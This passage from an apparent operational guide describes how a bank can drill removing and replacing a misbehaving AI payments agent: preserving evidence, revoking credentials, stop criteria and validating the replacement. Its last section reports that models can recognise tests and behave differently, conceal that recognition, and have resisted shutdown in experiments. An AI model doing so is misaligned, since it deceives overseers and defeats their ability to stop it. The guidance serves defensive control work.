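**Saving the evidence.** CoSAI recommends making copies for investigators before containing an incident, because containment can destroy evidence. But if copying takes ten minutes and the agent keeps working, the delay adds another 75 suspect decisions to a full removal. Engineers can avoid most of these by first withdrawing the agent's power to release or block payments, then copying its memory, instructions, documents and queued tasks, and then shutting it down. They should also keep its original answers, since a model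 may answer differently when asked the same question again.

**Revoking access.** *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's cybersecurity agency and its partners abroad, recommends a register of every agent and its keys. Operators should regularly compare the register with the agents running and refuse access to any agent or key not on it. The guidance also favors credentials that expire when a job ends, which limits the damage from any that engineers forget to revoke.

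After revoking the trial credentials, engineers should try to use each one and confirm that the system refuses it. They also need to cancel the agent's scheduled tasks and queued instructions for the trial payments. SANS suggests asking how long it would take to replace every credential and when the organisation last did so "for real rather than on paper". In the live trial, engineers can time the replacement of only the credentials it uses, so they should time the full set on a test copy.

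The controller can check how thorough the engineers are by planting ten harmless scheduled tasks and spare credentials beforehand. If the engineers find eight, they have probably also missed about a fifth of the real ones, provided the planted ones were about as hard to find.

The live part of the drill stops when the queue reaches 480 payments, which is 12 hours' work at 40 an hour. The bank estimates that this will happen at hour 30, before any customer has waited more than about ten hours. With the agent back and the extra help still in place, staff can clear the queue in about 14 hours.

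The controller should also stop the drill early if a real incident begins elsewhere in the bank or if fraud losses pass an agreed amount. Fraud losses make a poor automatic trigger, though, because a single large theft could end a drill that was otherwise going well. Similarly, Netflix had to raise its threshold for error counts substantially because one faulty device could push them up. At Google, experts watch all tests from a command centre and reverse any that go wrong, but its drills have still caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue.

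The bank should leave some payments out of the trial. If it already knows that it cannot process hospital payroll without the agent, it would learn nothing by delaying wages. Google exempts such services but counts them as having failed, and the bank should do the same.

**Validating the replacement.** The team keeps testing the new model after the agent has resumed work, because how long validation takes is one of the main things the bank wants to learn. The team sets pass marks before it sees any results. It tests the new model on 2,000 old payments whose correct answers people worked out independently, repeats the attack from the scenario, and then runs the model on copies of payments for a week. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* cautions that existing evaluations only partly reflect real conditions, so the replacement should start with the trial payments alone. At 45 an hour,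 it will make 7,560 real decisions in its first week, which staff can sample.

If validation takes 300 hours, the bank will know that it would miss its limit by more than a week in a full removal, and no customer will have waited as long as half a day during the drill.

### When the model may recognise the drill

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that language models can often distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when they do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that one newer model was better at recognizing tests than its predecessor but said so less often. Gruetzemacher also cites experiments in which AI systems resisted shutdown.

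A model's cooperation in a drill is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in a real removal. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is misaligned. Suppose also that a sound agent would always accept the drill, and that a misaligned one would accept it 95% of the time, either because it recognised the test or because it had no reason to resist. After a smooth drill, the bank should lower its estimate only to about 9.5%.

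The bank should isolate the agent without relying on the agent's help for any step. Engineers should revoke its access through systems it cannot change and confirm the result from records it cannot edit. If they need the agent to list its own tasks or close its own connections during the drill, the controller should mark that step as failed, even if the agent cooperates.
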